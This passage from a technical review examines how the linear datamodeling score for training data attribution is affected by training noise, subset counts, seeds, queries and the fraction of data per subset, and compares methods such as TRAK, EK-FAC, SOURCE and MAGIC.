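Vary and colleagues tested the assumption in two ways. They checked whether pairs of sums and outputs lie as far from their average as a normal distribution predicts, and whether the outputs alone have heavy tails, meaning too many extreme values. On the CIFAR-10 bank, the outputs of single runs had heavy tails, but these faded after averaging over seeds. On QNLI, the tails of the outputs looked normal, but the distances of the pairs did not, even after averaging. On WikiText-2, both departures from normality grew with averaging.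 Since averaging reduces noise, this suggests that the expected outputs are not normally distributed and that noise had partly hidden this.

The effect on the score was small. In a direct test of the conversion, the extra error was at most 0.004 on WikiText-2 and 0.0014 on the other two datasets. One reason is that the Pearson and Spearman correlations of a normal distribution never differ by more than 0.018, so the conversion changes little and the normality assumption mostly affects the third decimal place of the LDS. Subtracting the noise variance, which is a much larger correction, doesn't depend on that assumption.

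These small errors are averages over hundreds or thousands of queries, and the error for a single query could be larger. If a query depends almost entirely on one training image, its outputs will form two clusters, one for the subsets that contain the image and one for the rest, and a normal distribution describes them badly. An evaluator who reports scores for individual queries should therefore check the conversion on those queries first.

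### Retraining as a predictor

The noise ceiling differs from the score of actual retraining. To measure the retraining score, the evaluator trains a second set of models on the same subsets and uses their outputs, in place of attribution sums, to predict those of the first set. An attribution method can score higher than retraining, even though it is meant to imitate it, because the retrained models' outputs contain training noise of their own.

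If the predictions average R₁ retrainings per subset and the outputs being predicted average R₂, with independent seeds, the noise increases the variance on both sides and the Pearson correlation is

1 / √( (1 + λ/R₁)(1 + λ/R₂) )

When one run is compared with another, this becomes 1/(1 + λ). On CIFAR-10, where the median λ is 3.43, that is about 0.23, while the noise ceiling for one run is 0.48. Comparing one run with an average of five gives 0.37, against a ceiling of 0.77. A method that estimated the expected output well could therefore score twice as high as a real retraining.

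Mlodozeniec, Eschenhagen and colleagues (2025) included such a baseline in *Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models*. Diffusion models generate images by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. The "exact retraining" baseline used one retrained model per subset to predict the average of five, so both the prediction and the target were noisy, the prediction more so. The queries were 200 images generated by the model under study. For each image, they measured the diffusion loss, which is the model's error when it removes noise from the image, and the ELBO, a lower bound on the log-probability the model gives the image. Their CIFAR-2 dataset has 5,000 pictures of cars and horses. They also used the 50,000 artworks in the training split of ArtBench, which has 60,000 in total.

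| Data and output | One retraining | Best attribution method | Estimated noise ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-2, loss | 0.503 | 0.267 | 0.85 |
| CIFAR-10, loss | 0.412 | 0.226 | 0.80 |
| ArtBench, loss | 0.213 | 0.169 | 0.62 |
| CIFAR-2, ELBO | 0.437 | 0.271 | 0.81 |
| CIFAR-10, ELBO | 0.164 | 0.154 | 0.56 |

The first two columns of scores are Mlodozeniec and colleagues' results. The best attribution method in every row was a version of influence functions, with its damping parameter tuned on the benchmark. The last column comes from solving the formula above for λ, with one run on one side and five on the other, and substituting it into the ceiling formula. These estimates are rough because they assume normal distributions, independent seeds and the same λ for every query.

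In the bottom row, the estimated ceiling is 0.56, so a better attribution method could still improve a great deal on the score of 0.154. Comparing that score only with the 0.164 for real retraining would hide this room for improvement, because single retrained models predict the average poorly in this case.

The low scores for retraining on larger datasets may also come less from randomness than from how little the choice of training data matters. Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that once the training set is large enough, the log-probability of a generated image is almost the same whichever half of the data the model trained on, and so are the loss and the ELBO. When σ_F² shrinks, λ rises even if training noise stays the same. A low LDS can then mean that training on a different half of the data would hardly have changed the output.

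### Average, single run or whole distribution

The correction and the ceiling both use the expected output F(S) as the correct target for predictions. Other researchers think this average leaves out what users want to know.

Ilyas and Engstrom want to explain single models, so they fix the randomness. Reusing a seed is not enough, because shuffling a shorter list of examples with the same seed can produce completely different batches. They keep the original batch at every training step and leave each removed example in its place with a weight of zero. Without training noise, the ceiling is 1 with a single run per subset, and an evaluator does not have to average noise out or subtract it.

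A method that perfectly predicts the average doesn't reach this ceiling. When ξ is fixed, ε(S, ξ) is no longer random, but it still varies from subset to subset, because the same initial weights can suit one subset better than another. The GPT-2 bank gives an idea of how far short such a method falls, because each seed was used for every subset and Vary and colleagues removed the shared offsets before estimating λ. At the median λ of 0.39, a perfect predictor of the average would have a correlation of about 0.85 with the outputs for one seed. The shortfall might be different when the subsets leave out only a few examples, as in the tests of MAGIC.

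Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, go in the opposite direction. They regard training as drawing a model from a probability distribution that depends on the dataset, and they want attribution to predict how the whole distribution changes when examples are removed. They define the influence of an example as the difference between the distribution of the model output with the example and the distribution without it. The definition leaves open how to measure the difference, and they consider three options:

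- the change in the mean;
- the change in the variance;
- the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one would have to move the values of one distribution to turn it into the other.

In this framework, the ordinary LDS tests only the change in the mean. In an artificial regression problem, removing one training point shifted the average prediction most, but removing a different point changed the distribution most. Removing the second point moved the average only modestly but made predictions vary much more between training runs. That point matters to someone who needs a training procedure to give repeatable results, yet an attribution method could leave it out without lowering its LDS.

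The researchers propose a distributional LDS to fill the gap. The evaluator trains many models on the full dataset and many on each subset, then measures how much each subset's distribution differs from the full dataset's. The attribution method has to predict these differences, and the score is again a Spearman correlation over subsets. The experiments used 20 subsets, each leaving out 10% of the data, with 50 seeds per subset. They tested small networks on predicting the strength of concrete and recognising handwritten digits from MNIST.

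The choice of measure changed which subsets counted as most influential. The researchers took the top 10% of subsets under each measure, or two out of 20, and computed the fraction that two measures shared. On the concrete data, the change in mean and the Wasserstein distance shared 47% of their top subsets, averaged over queries. For the change in variance, the overlap was 8%, slightly below the 10% that two unrelated rankings would give. On the digits, the overlaps were 54% and 11%.

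Some of this disagreement may be noise. A variance estimated from 50 runs has a standard error of about 20% if the outputs are normally distributed. Leaving out a tenth of the data may well change the variance by less than that, and the ranking by change in variance would then be partly random. The overlap between the mean and the Wasserstein distance is less affected by this noise, and it suggests the two measures partly agree but can't replace each other.

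The distributional score also revealed differences between methods that did not show up in the ordinary LDS. Influence functions use the curvature of the loss, and a common approximation ignores how parameters in different parts of the network interact. This approximation made a visible difference only under the Wasserstein version. Rescaling the predictions of EK-FAC helped slightly under the Wasserstein and variance versions but left the ordinary LDS unchanged. This is expected because the ordinary score ignores scale, whereas shifts on the wrong scale can give the predicted distributions the wrong spread. The change in variance was the hardest to predict, and only unrolled differentiation, which traces the effect of an example through every training step, did so reasonably well.

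Mlodozeniec and colleagues recommend the Wasserstein version for future benchmarks. However, a distance is never negative, so it can't show whether removing a group of examples raised or lowered the output. Many uses of attribution need this direction as well as the size of the change. For example, someone looking for the data behind a harmful behaviour would still have to look at the mean.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues attribute the failure of influence functions to predict the effects of leaving out single examples to noise, whereas other researchers had blamed the method. The signal is so small that λ is enormous, and a single run per example can show almost no correlation, however good the predictions are. When Mlodozeniec and colleagues averaged over more and more seeds on the concrete data, the correlation between the predicted and actual means rose from near 0 to almost 0.9, but this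 took hundreds of seeds per example. They used unrolled differentiation for the predictions and chose the seeds of the original and retrained models independently. Fixing the randomness is therefore not the only way to get good predictions for single examples, at least for a small network. But it takes much less compute than hundreds of retrainings, and it shows how leaving out an example changes one particular model, which an average can't show.

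The average is the better target for decisions about data for future training runs, since nobody knows in advance which seed the final model will use. The evidence for scoring whole distributions still comes from small networks and few subsets. The CIFAR-10 bank, with 40 seeds for each of 300 subsets, could support a larger test if someone added a comparable number of models trained on the full dataset.

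## How many subsets, seeds and queries are needed

An evaluator has to choose the number of subsets (M), seeds per subset (R) and queries (Q) before training anything. The number of training runs is MR.

### Published protocols

The SOURCE paper kept Park and colleagues' 100 subsets but trained from five seeds per subset for language models to 100 for small regression networks. *Intriguing Properties of Data Attribution on Diffusion Models* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2023) adapted TRAK to diffusion models as D-TRAK and evaluated it with 64 subsets and three seeds. For the benchmarks in the dattri library, Deng and colleagues trained 100 models per task on random halves of the data. They used 50 to compute attribution scores and the other 50 for the LDS, apparently with one model per subset.

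| Evaluation | Subsets (M) | Seeds per subset (R) | Subset fraction (α) | Queries (Q) | Training runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK | 100 | 5 | 0.5 | 2,000 | 500 |
| SOURCE, regression | 100 | 100 | 0.5 | up to 2,000 | 10,000 |
| SOURCE, MNIST | 100 | 10 | 0.5 | up to 2,000 | 1,000 |
| SOURCE, CIFAR-10 | 100 | 20 | 0.5 | up to 2,000 | 2,000 |
| SOURCE, language models | 100 | 5 | 0.5 | up to 2,000 | 500 |
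| D-TRAK | 64 | 3 | 0.5 | 1,000 real and 1,000 generated images | 192 |
| dattri | 50 | 1 | 0.5 | 178 to 500 | 50 |

The quanda documentation recommends 100 subset models, which would add a row with 100 runs. These totals cover one task and one subset fraction, and they exclude the models that the attribution methods themselves need.

The differences in R affect reported scores more than the differences in M do, because more seeds raise the noise ceiling. If the training noise is the same, a method that scores 0.27 on CIFAR-10 under the TRAK protocol would score about 0.32 under the SOURCE protocol.

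### Random error and bias

An estimated LDS can be wrong in two ways. The first is random error, since a different draw of subsets would give a somewhat different score. This error is equally likely to raise or lower the score, and it shrinks as M grows. For a single query with no true relation between sums and outputs, the standard deviation of the score is 1/√(M − 1), which is 0.14 for 50 subsets, 0.13 for 64, 0.1 for 100 (as given earlier) and 0.05 for 400.

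Averaging repeated evaluations doesn't remove bias, because bias shifts the score in the same direction each time. The attenuation described above is one such bias. The Spearman correlation introduces another, which depends on M and would remain even if training were deterministic.

### Why few subsets lower the Spearman correlation

The size of this bias depends on a second measure of rank agreement, Kendall's correlation. It is the share of pairs that two lists put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. In the worked example at the start, the method ordered 13 of 15 pairs of subsets correctly, so its Kendall correlation was (13 − 2)/15 = 0.73, while its Spearman correlation was 0.89. Kendall's correlation is usually written τ, which is unrelated to the attribution scores τᵢ here.

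The bias comes from the way ranks are computed. A subset's rank, counting from the lowest, is 1 plus the number of other subsets below it. Computing the Spearman correlation involves multiplying each subset's rank by sum and its rank by output. Multiplying out the two counts gives (M − 1)² pairs of comparisons for each subset. Each pair tests whether the subset has a higher sum than some other subset and whether it has a higher output than some other subset.

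In (M − 1)(M − 2) of these pairs, the two comparisons involve different other subsets. Both come out positive with probability (ρ + 3)/12, where ρ is the Spearman correlation over all possible subsets. In the remaining M − 1 pairs, both comparisons involve the same other subset. They then test whether sums and outputs agree on the order of one pair, and both come out positive with probability (τ + 1)/4. The expected product of the two ranks is therefore

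M + (M − 1)(τ + 1)/4 + (M − 1)(M − 2)(ρ + 3)/12

where the leading M comes from the 1s in the ranks. Putting this into the formula for the sample Spearman correlation gives

expected sample correlation = ((M − 2)ρ + 3τ) / (M + 1)

bias = 3(τ − ρ) / (M + 1)

The expected value of the sample Spearman correlation is a weighted average of the population Spearman correlation ρ and the Kendall correlation τ. With fewer subsets, τ gets more weight, which usually biases the result toward zero. For example, suppose the sums and outputs follow a joint normal distribution with a Pearson correlation of 0.5. Then ρ = (6/π) · arcsin(0.25) = 0.483 and τ = (2/π) · arcsin(0.5) = 0.333. With M subsets, the bias is −0.448/(M + 1), which is about −0.041 for 10 subsets and −0.004 for 100.

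For weakly correlated normal variables, τ is about two thirds of ρ, so the bias is close to −ρ/(M + 1). An evaluation with M subsets therefore underestimates a typical LDS by a fraction of roughly 1/(M + 1). The underestimate is 1% for the TRAK protocol, 1.5% for D-TRAK and 2% for dattri, which gives little reason to distrust published scores. It becomes serious with very few subsets, reaching about 20% with four.

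### Removing the bias

Vary and colleagues remove it with an estimator that the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1948:

corrected correlation = ((M + 1)ρ̂ − 3τ̂) / (M − 2)

Here ρ̂ and τ̂ are the Spearman and Kendall correlations computed from the M subsets. The correction needs at least three subsets. It requires no further training because both correlations use the same sums and outputs. In the normal example with 10 subsets, the expected values are 0.442 for ρ̂ and 0.333 for τ̂, and (11 × 0.442 − 3 × 0.333)/8 recovers 0.483. The formula assumes independently drawn subsets and no ties. A method that gives most training examples a score of zero can produce tied sums, so an evaluator should check for ties before applying the correction.

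The corrected value can also be computed as an average over all groups of three subsets. Each group counts as 1 if the two orderings of its subsets are identical or differ by one swap of neighbours, and as −1 otherwise. With only three subsets, the corrected value is therefore either 1 or −1.

A drawback of the correction is that such an average can miss real mistakes. In the six-subset example at the start, the method's ranking had two separate swaps, but no group of three contains both. The corrected value would be 1.0, compared with 0.886 for the ordinary correlation. That example needed no correction, because its six subsets were the only ones possible. The corrected estimate is right on average but has more random error for a single query. With four subsets and no true relation, its standard deviation is 0.74, compared with 0.58 for the ordinary correlation.

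The trade is worthwhile when there are many queries to average over. Vary and colleagues tested the correction on CIFAR-10 with TRAK scores from 100 models and 2,000 queries. They drew between 4 and 128 subsets at random from their bank of 300, repeated each draw 2,500 times, and compared the results with a reference, the ordinary score on all 300. With four subsets, the corrected score's root-mean-square error was 3.2% of the reference score. With 32 subsets, the corrected score was as accurate as the ordinary score with 96.

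These figures describe how many subsets are needed when everything else is plentiful. Each output was averaged over 40 seeds, so even the four-subset estimate used 160 trained models. The gains were similar when Vary and colleagues used only five seeds and added MNIST and two more attribution methods, EK-FAC and SOURCE. But the reference then also used five seeds, so attenuation didn't count as an error.

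The 300-subset reference also has a small bias, about 0.3% by the rule above. Vary and colleagues adjusted the formula to target that reference rather than the score over all possible subsets, which makes the comparison fair but leaves out the reference's own random error. The 3.2% error is for the average and does not measure the error for single queries. With four subsets, the ordinary Spearman correlation for one query can only take values 0.2 apart, such as 0.4 or 0.6.

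### Dividing a budget between subsets and seeds

With a fixed budget of N = MR training runs, using more seeds per subset means using fewer subsets. The table gives approximate errors for several ways of dividing 500 training runs, assuming a query with a true correlation of 0.40 and the CIFAR-10 noise-to-signal ratio of 3.43.

| Seeds (R) | Subsets (M) | Lost to training noise | Lost to finite-subset bias | Random error for one query |
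|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 0.210 | under 0.001 | 0.045 |
| 2 | 250 | 0.157 | 0.001 | 0.063 |
| 5 | 100 | 0.092 | 0.003 | 0.101 |
| 10 | 50 | 0.055 | 0.007 | 0.143 |
| 20 | 25 | 0.030 | 0.014 | 0.204 |
| 50 | 10 | 0.013 | 0.035 | 0.333 |

For this one query, the usual five seeds are close to the best choice. The typical error, combining the biases and the random error, is about 0.14 with five seeds, compared with 0.17 with two and 0.16 with ten. For an average over thousands of queries, the random error is much smaller, so most of the error comes from the biases. They add up to 0.095 with five seeds and 0.044 with 20, so 25 subsets with 20 seeds each would give a more accurate average than the standard 100 subsets with five. On a task with less training noise, such as fine-tuning GPT-2, the best number of seeds would be lower.

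The error of plain averaging falls slowly as the budget grows, because the evaluator has to divide the budget between subsets and seeds. Random error is roughly proportional to √(R/N), and the loss to training noise is roughly proportional to λ/R. Vary and colleagues show that the best balance has R growing in proportion to λ^(2/3) N^(1/3). With eight times the budget, this means doubling the seeds and quadrupling the subsets, which halves both errors and gives the N^(−1/3) rate mentioned above.

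An evaluator who subtracts the estimated noise variance no longer needs extra seeds to reduce attenuation. R can stay at a small fixed number, and all additional runs can go to new subsets. The error then falls at the N^(−1/2) rate, so eight times the budget cuts it by a factor of √8, or about 2.8.

The correction enlarges random error because it divides the observed correlation by the noise ceiling. In the two-seed example, the ceiling is 0.61, so the random error for one query rises from 0.063 to about 0.10. With five seeds and 100 subsets, the corrected estimate would have a random error of about 0.13. These figures don't include the error in the noise estimate, which is largest when there are few seeds and a lot of noise.

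Vary and colleagues proved an upper bound on the error that does allow for this. The bound is proportional to (1 + λ/R)√(R/N), so for a given N it is smallest when R equals λ. This suggests three or four seeds for CIFAR-10 and the minimum of two for the two language models. The real error may be smallest at a different R, and their experiments with the correction tried only two and five seeds. Two seeds on as many subsets as possible is still a sensible default, with perhaps one or two more seeds for small networks trained from scratch.

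An evaluator can also combine the two corrections. Vary and colleagues first average the finite-subset-corrected Spearman correlation over queries and convert it to a Pearson correlation. They then multiply it by the ratio of the noise-corrected to the ordinary Pearson correlation, both averaged over queries, and convert the result back to a Spearman correlation. Because the conversions are nonlinear, the combined estimate may be slightly biased, even though the finite-subset correction alone is unbiased.

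### What more queries add

Once the models are trained, extra queries usually take little compute. For an image classifier, each query takes one evaluation per model, so the TRAK protocol needs a million evaluations for its 500 models and 2,000 queries. But more queries can't replace more training runs, because averaging over queries removes neither the finite-subset bias nor the attenuation. If using only four subsets lowers every query's score by 20%, the average is also 20% too low. Vary and colleagues compared 1, 100 and 1,000 queries and found that adding queries reduced the variance but not the finite-subset bias, which eventually became the main error.

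Queries can't fully replace subsets as a way to reduce random error either, because all of them share the same subsets and the same trained models. Two photographs of similar cats depend on many of the same training images. If the sampled subsets happen to make the method look good on one photograph, they will probably do so on the other as well. Suppose the score for a single query has variance v, and c is the average correlation between the errors of two queries. The variance of the average over Q queries is then

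v · (c + (1 − c)/Q)

The second term shrinks as Q grows, but the first stays the same. With 100 subsets, v is about 0.01. If c is also 0.01, the standard deviation of the average is 0.0141 for 100 queries, 0.0102 for 2,000 and 0.0100 for infinitely many. Doubling the number of subsets would reduce all three by about 30%.

The uncertainties reported by Zheng and colleagues suggest that this overlap varies a great deal between methods. With 64 subsets and 1,000 independent queries, the average should have a standard deviation of about 0.004. On CIFAR-2, their resampling gave 0.003 to 0.005 for D-TRAK and TRAK, so the queries there behaved almost as if independent. On generated images from ArtBench-2, a set of paintings in two styles, it gave 0.013 for a method that scores training images by their CLIP similarity to the query, which is the precision expected from about 90 independent queries.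 A likely reason is that CLIP similarity gives the training images nearly the same scores for all queries in the same style.

More queries make the average more representative. If the true LDS varies between queries with a standard deviation of 0.2, the choice of queries alone adds an error of about 0.03 to an average over 50 queries and less than 0.005 to an average over 2,000. Limited compute can still keep Q low, for MAGIC and for other methods. Park and colleagues computed the original form of influence functions for only 50 to 100 queries because each query required thousands of compute-intensive matrix operations.

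Measuring the model output can also take a lot of compute. A diffusion model's loss on an image is an average over many amounts and patterns of added noise. Zheng and colleagues estimated it using 1,000 noise levels with three random patterns each, or 3,000 evaluations per image for each model. For 192 models and 2,000 images, this comes to more than a billion evaluations per dataset.

### What a bootstrap interval covers

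Most papers estimate the uncertainty of the LDS by bootstrapping over subsets. The researcher draws M subsets with replacement from the existing M, recomputes the score, and repeats this many times, without training any new models. The middle 95% of the scores forms a 95% interval. Park and colleagues report these intervals, whereas Zheng and colleagues report the standard deviation of the resampled scores. Doubling that standard deviation makes it roughly comparable to half the width of a 95% interval.

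The interval covers the random error from the choice of subsets. If each subset has its own seeds, it also covers the scatter from training noise, because each subset is resampled together with its noisy output. With shared seeds, as in the GPT-2 bank, the interval may be somewhat wrong.

Several other errors stay outside the interval:

- The attenuation from training noise and the finite-subset bias both remain, because the resampled scores scatter around a score that is already too low.
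- The queries stay fixed, so the interval doesn't show how the score would change with other test examples. An evaluator can cover this by resampling the queries as well.
- The attribution scores stay fixed too. Many methods depend on the particular trained model they start from or on random projections, and another run would give different scores. Measuring this requires running the method again on new models.

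A narrow interval can therefore lie entirely below the noise-free score. In the 500-run example with five seeds, a true correlation of 0.40 gives an expected result of about 0.305. If averaging over queries reduced the standard deviation to 0.01, the interval would run from roughly 0.285 to 0.325.

To compare two methods, an interval for the difference between their scores is more informative than a separate interval for each. Both methods are scored on the same subsets and the same noisy outputs, so part of their random error is shared and cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. The difference may therefore be clear even when the separate intervals overlap. For each resample of the subsets, the evaluator should score both methods and record the difference.

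The finite-subset correction assumes no ties, but bootstrapping can draw the same subset twice, and the two copies tie with each other in both lists. A jackknife avoids duplicates. Vary and colleagues used one for a related check on their estimates. They divided the subsets at random into 20 groups, left out one group at a time, and calculated a standard error from how much the result changed.

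## The fraction of the data in each subset

The published protocols compared above all use α = 0.5, although the definition of the LDS allows other fractions. On CIFAR-10, each subset omits 25,000 training images at α = 0.5 and 500 at α = 0.99.

### What changes with α

As α rises, the retrained models become more like the model under study, which was trained on all the data. They also become more like each other, so their outputs vary less between subsets and training noise hides more of the differences. Additive predictions usually become more accurate, because many attribution methods estimate effects at the full dataset and larger subsets are closer to it.

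The effect of an example also depends on α. Park and colleagues point out that the difference-of-means estimate described earlier is essentially the example's leave-one-out effect, averaged over random subsets of the chosen size. The estimate measures the effect of adding a photograph to a random half of the data when α = 0.5, and to nearly all of the data when α = 0.99.

Suppose the training set contains two identical copies of a photograph. A random half of the data omits the second copy 50% of the time, while a random 99% omits it only 1% of the time. Each copy therefore matters much more at α = 0.5. An attribution method gives each copy one score, which can't be exactly right at both fractions.

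### The variance between subsets

If effects are additive, a short formula gives the variance of the expected output across subsets, written σ_F² above. Let τᵢ now stand for the true effect of example i, and let xᵢ be 1 if the example is in the subset and 0 if it isn't. The expected output is then a constant plus Σ xᵢτᵢ. Each xᵢ has variance α(1 − α). Because all subsets have the same size, including one example makes every other example slightly less likely to appear, so any two of the xᵢ have a covariance of −α(1 − α)/(n − 1). Adding up all the variances and covariances gives

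σ_F² = nα(1 − α)s²

where s² is the variance of the individual effects, computed with n − 1 in the denominator. The average effect drops out. If every example helped equally, all subsets of the same size would give the same expected output.

The worked example at the start confirms the formula. Its scores of 4, 1, 0 and −2 have a variance of 6.25. With n = 4 and α = 0.5, nα(1 − α) equals 1, so the six possible sums should also have a variance of 6.25, and they do.

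The factor α(1 − α) peaks at 0.25 when α = 0.5. At α = 0.99 it is 0.0099, about 25 times smaller. The table below illustrates how this would change the noise ceiling on CIFAR-10. Its values are extrapolated from the median λ of 3.43 that Vary and colleagues estimated at α = 0.5, assuming that individual effects and training noise stay the same at every other fraction.

| Subset fraction | Images left out | Signal variance relative to α = 0.5 | λ | Pearson ceiling, R = 5 | Seeds needed for a ceiling of 0.77 |
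|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25,000 | 1 | 3.43 | 0.77 | 5 |
| 0.75 | 12,500 | 0.75 | 4.6 | 0.72 | 7 |
| 0.9 | 5,000 | 0.36 | 9.5 | 0.59 | 14 |
| 0.99 | 500 | 0.04 | 87 | 0.23 | 126 |
| 1 − 1/n | 1 | 0.00008 | 43,000 | 0.01 | 62,500 |

With 99% of the data in each subset and the usual five seeds, even a perfect predictor of the expected output would score only 0.23. For GPT-2, where λ is 0.39 at one half, the same calculation shows that raising the fraction from one half to 99% lowers the maximum five-seed score from 0.96 to 0.58.

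Neither assumption is likely to hold exactly. An example probably has a smaller effect when more of the other data is present, as with the duplicate photograph, and this would push λ higher still. But models trained on more data may differ less from seed to seed, which would push λ lower. The three retraining banks all use random halves, so they can't show which effect is larger.

Subtracting the estimated noise variance removes the attenuation, but small removals still take far more computation. Under the error bound given earlier, the number of training runs needed is proportional to λ when the evaluator chooses the best number of seeds. Moving from α = 0.5 to 0.99 would take about 25 times as many runs for the same accuracy. Each run would also take about twice as long, because the model trains on nearly twice as many images.

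Removing only a small fraction of the data also leaves many scores untested. With 100 subsets at α = 0.99, about 37% of the training images (0.99¹⁰⁰) would appear in every subset. The score of such an image adds the same amount to every sum, so it has no effect on the LDS. At α = 0.5, an image almost never appears in every subset.

The variance formula gives the same value for 0.25 and 0.75, but models trained on 75% of the data are closer to the model under study. Going from 0.5 to 0.75 reduces the signal variance by only a quarter, so 0.75 looks like a workable compromise for anyone uneasy about halving the training set.

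### Leaving out a single example

The largest possible fraction below 1 is 1 − 1/n, where each subset leaves out exactly one of the n training examples. The sum of the attribution scores for a subset is then the total for all examples minus the missing example's score. The output of the model retrained on that subset is the full-data output minus the missing example's leave-one-out effect. The total and the full-data output are the same for every subset, so they don't affect the ranking, and the LDS is the Spearman correlation between attribution scores and leave-one-out effects.

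In the worked example, the scores are 4, 1, 0 and −2, which add up to 3. Leaving out each example in turn gives sums of −1, 2, 3 and 5, so the higher an example's score, the lower the sum without it. If the method is accurate, the retrained outputs follow the same order as these sums, so the correlation is positive.

The leave-one-out test that Park and colleagues set aside when they proposed the LDS is therefore an extreme case of the LDS. Its signal variance is about s², the variance of one effect. This is n/4 times smaller than when each subset has half the data, or 1,500 times smaller with 6,000 training examples. Even a task with very little noise, say a λ of 0.1 at one half, would have a λ of 150 here, and its ceiling with ten seeds would be 0.25.

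Bae and colleagues measured the LDS at this extreme and found that it dropped sharply for every method they tested. They connect the drop with earlier studies that found leave-one-out effects unreliable for evaluating attribution. The formula predicts such a drop even for a perfect method, so the drop is weak evidence that the methods fail on single examples. Mlodozeniec and colleagues' experiment with hundreds of seeds per example, described earlier, supports this reading.

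### Do method rankings depend on α?

Bae and colleagues found that, away from that extreme, the methods' ranking mostly stayed the same across subset fractions. SOURCE had the highest LDS over a wide range of α, ahead of TRAK, TracIn, influence functions and representation similarity. These comparisons used attribution scores from a single training run. Because the ranking was stable, they reported results for their remaining tasks only at α = 0.5.

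This is the best available evidence that one half is an adequate standard for ranking methods. It is also roughly what we would expect if changing α mainly changed the noise, since noise hardly affects the order of the methods.

In a narrower check on CIFAR-2, Park and colleagues computed TRAK scores from models trained on random halves of the data, then evaluated them on subsets with α = 0.5 and α = 0.75. The LDS values of individual test images were highly correlated between the two fractions, with some loss of accuracy at 0.75. They conclude that scores computed at one fraction generalise well to others.

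Their check is limited. By the formula, the signal variance at 0.75 is three quarters of its peak, so the two conditions are similar. Part of the agreement may also come from noise, because an image with noisy outputs at one fraction probably has noisy outputs at the other and scores low on both. The comparison used only one model per subset, which makes these differences between images larger. Testing only TRAK also can't show whether another method would overtake it when the fraction changes.

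Park and colleagues cite their removal experiments as evidence for fractions near 1. In the fact-tracing test described earlier, they removed TRAK's top 500 texts for each fact. The lists shared many texts, so they removed about 18,000 in total, or 1.1% of the training set. TRAK's scores thus remained useful for a removal of about the size that α = 0.99 implies, although in the main experiments the models used to compute the scores were each trained on half of the training set.

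One result from Bae and colleagues suggests the opposite. When they averaged attribution scores over ten models, another method had a higher LDS than SOURCE on CIFAR-10 at α = 0.5. But SOURCE did better in a test that removed the top-ranked training images for a test image and checked whether retrained models then misclassified it. The two tests differ in more than the amount of data removed, since the second uses only the top-ranked images. Still, a user who wanted to delete a few influential images would have chosen the wrong method by relying on the LDS at α = 0.5.

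### MAGIC and small random removals

For each training example, MAGIC computes βᵢ, the slope of the model output with respect to that example's weight when all weights equal 1. Its prediction for a subset S is

predicted output = full-data output − Σ βᵢ, summed over all i not in S

This is a first-order Taylor expansion, which approximates a curve by its tangent. With βᵢ as the attribution scores, the approximation ranks subsets in the same order as the sums in the LDS.

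As the evaluator removes more data, the slopes change. If they change at a constant rate, removing 20% of the data changes them 20 times as much as removing 1%. Multiplying all the slopes by the same positive factor would leave the LDS unchanged, so the score falls only because different examples' slopes change by different factors.

Ilyas and Engstrom tested this on three tasks, with every random choice in training fixed:

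- ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, with 50 test images as queries;
- GPT-2 fine-tuned on WikiText, with 50 test passages;
- Gemma-2B fine-tuned on about 300,000 examples of instructions and answers, with 32 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models.

MAGIC scored 0.96 on CIFAR-10 and 0.97 on Gemma-2B with 1% of the training data removed, and its scores declined only gradually as more was removed. TRAK and EK-FAC stayed below 0.4 at every fraction tested.

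MAGIC also predicted the size of the changes. For randomly chosen queries, its predicted losses nearly equalled the true losses of the retrained models. The predictions of TRAK and EK-FAC were the wrong order of magnitude, so Ilyas and Engstrom had to rescale them to fit on the same plot. The LDS doesn't depend on scale, so this accuracy doesn't raise MAGIC's score.

Fixing the randomness is essential when so little data is removed. In the CIFAR-10 illustration, one run per subset with a fresh seed would have a ceiling of only 0.11 at α = 0.99, so a score of 0.96 would be impossible. Fixed seeds are not enough if training is very sensitive to small changes, because leaving out 500 images can then scatter the outputs almost as much as changing the seed would. MAGIC therefore needs smooth training, in which doubling a small change to an example's weight roughly doubles its effect. If a training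 procedure isn't smooth, one workaround is to train for a few hundred steps first and attribute only what happens afterwards, though this ignores the data used in those first steps.

### Why other methods score low

Before MAGIC, it was unclear whether attribution methods had a low LDS on neural networks because additive scores are too simple to predict retrained models, because training noise hides correct predictions, or because the attribution scores are inaccurate. MAGIC's LDS of 0.96 on CIFAR-10 shows that additive scores can predict the effect of leaving out a random 1% of the training data almost perfectly. Existing methods reached about 0.25 on the same retrained models, so neither the additive form nor the randomness of retraining can explain their low LDS there.

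TRAK and EK-FAC compute their scores from a network's final parameters, without accounting for how training reached them. Influence functions such as EK-FAC also assume that training has reached a unique optimum, which is unrealistic for neural networks.

Some of the gap may come from the fixed seeds, which put methods that estimate average behaviour at a disadvantage. To check this, one could average MAGIC's scores over many seeds and test the average against retrainings with one particular seed. If the average still scored far above 0.25, poor approximation would be the main problem with the older methods.

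The results explain less about low scores at α = 0.5. Half the data is far from the full dataset, so the exact slopes at the full dataset may no longer predict well. Ilyas and Engstrom describe MAGIC as in some sense optimal among linear predictors, but only for predictions close to the full dataset. At α = 0.5, the best additive scores are those of the datamodel oracle, which reflect effects averaged over random halves of the data. A method with no errors in it could therefore do well at α = 0.99 and still do worse than other methods at α = 0.5.

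### Choosing a fraction

One half suits measurement because it gives the strongest signal, tests every training example, and keeps each retraining short. Most published scores and the existing retraining banks also use it, and an evaluator would have to rebuild those banks for any other fraction. Scores at different fractions aren't comparable, so anyone who tested a new method only at α = 0.95 would also have to compute new scores for every competing method.

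The argument for small removals is that they resemble practical uses of attribution. A company that deletes suspect files or withdraws one photographer's pictures usually keeps well over 99% of its data and wants to know how its current model would change. A model trained on half as much data may have learned different things from those files. This argument is strong for deletion but weaker for data selection, where a developer may keep only a small part of a large pool, so an α of one half or lower is closer to the real decision.

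Removing a small random subset doesn't closely resemble a real deletion either, because a real deletion may target similar images. Among 500 random images, helpful and harmful effects largely cancel. If each image has an effect of the same size and a random sign, their total effect has a standard deviation of about 22 times that size, compared with a total of 500 times that size if the images are similar and all push the output in the same direction. A targeted removal can therefore produce a clear change with few seeds, even when the effect of removing the same number of random images would be too small to distinguish from noise.

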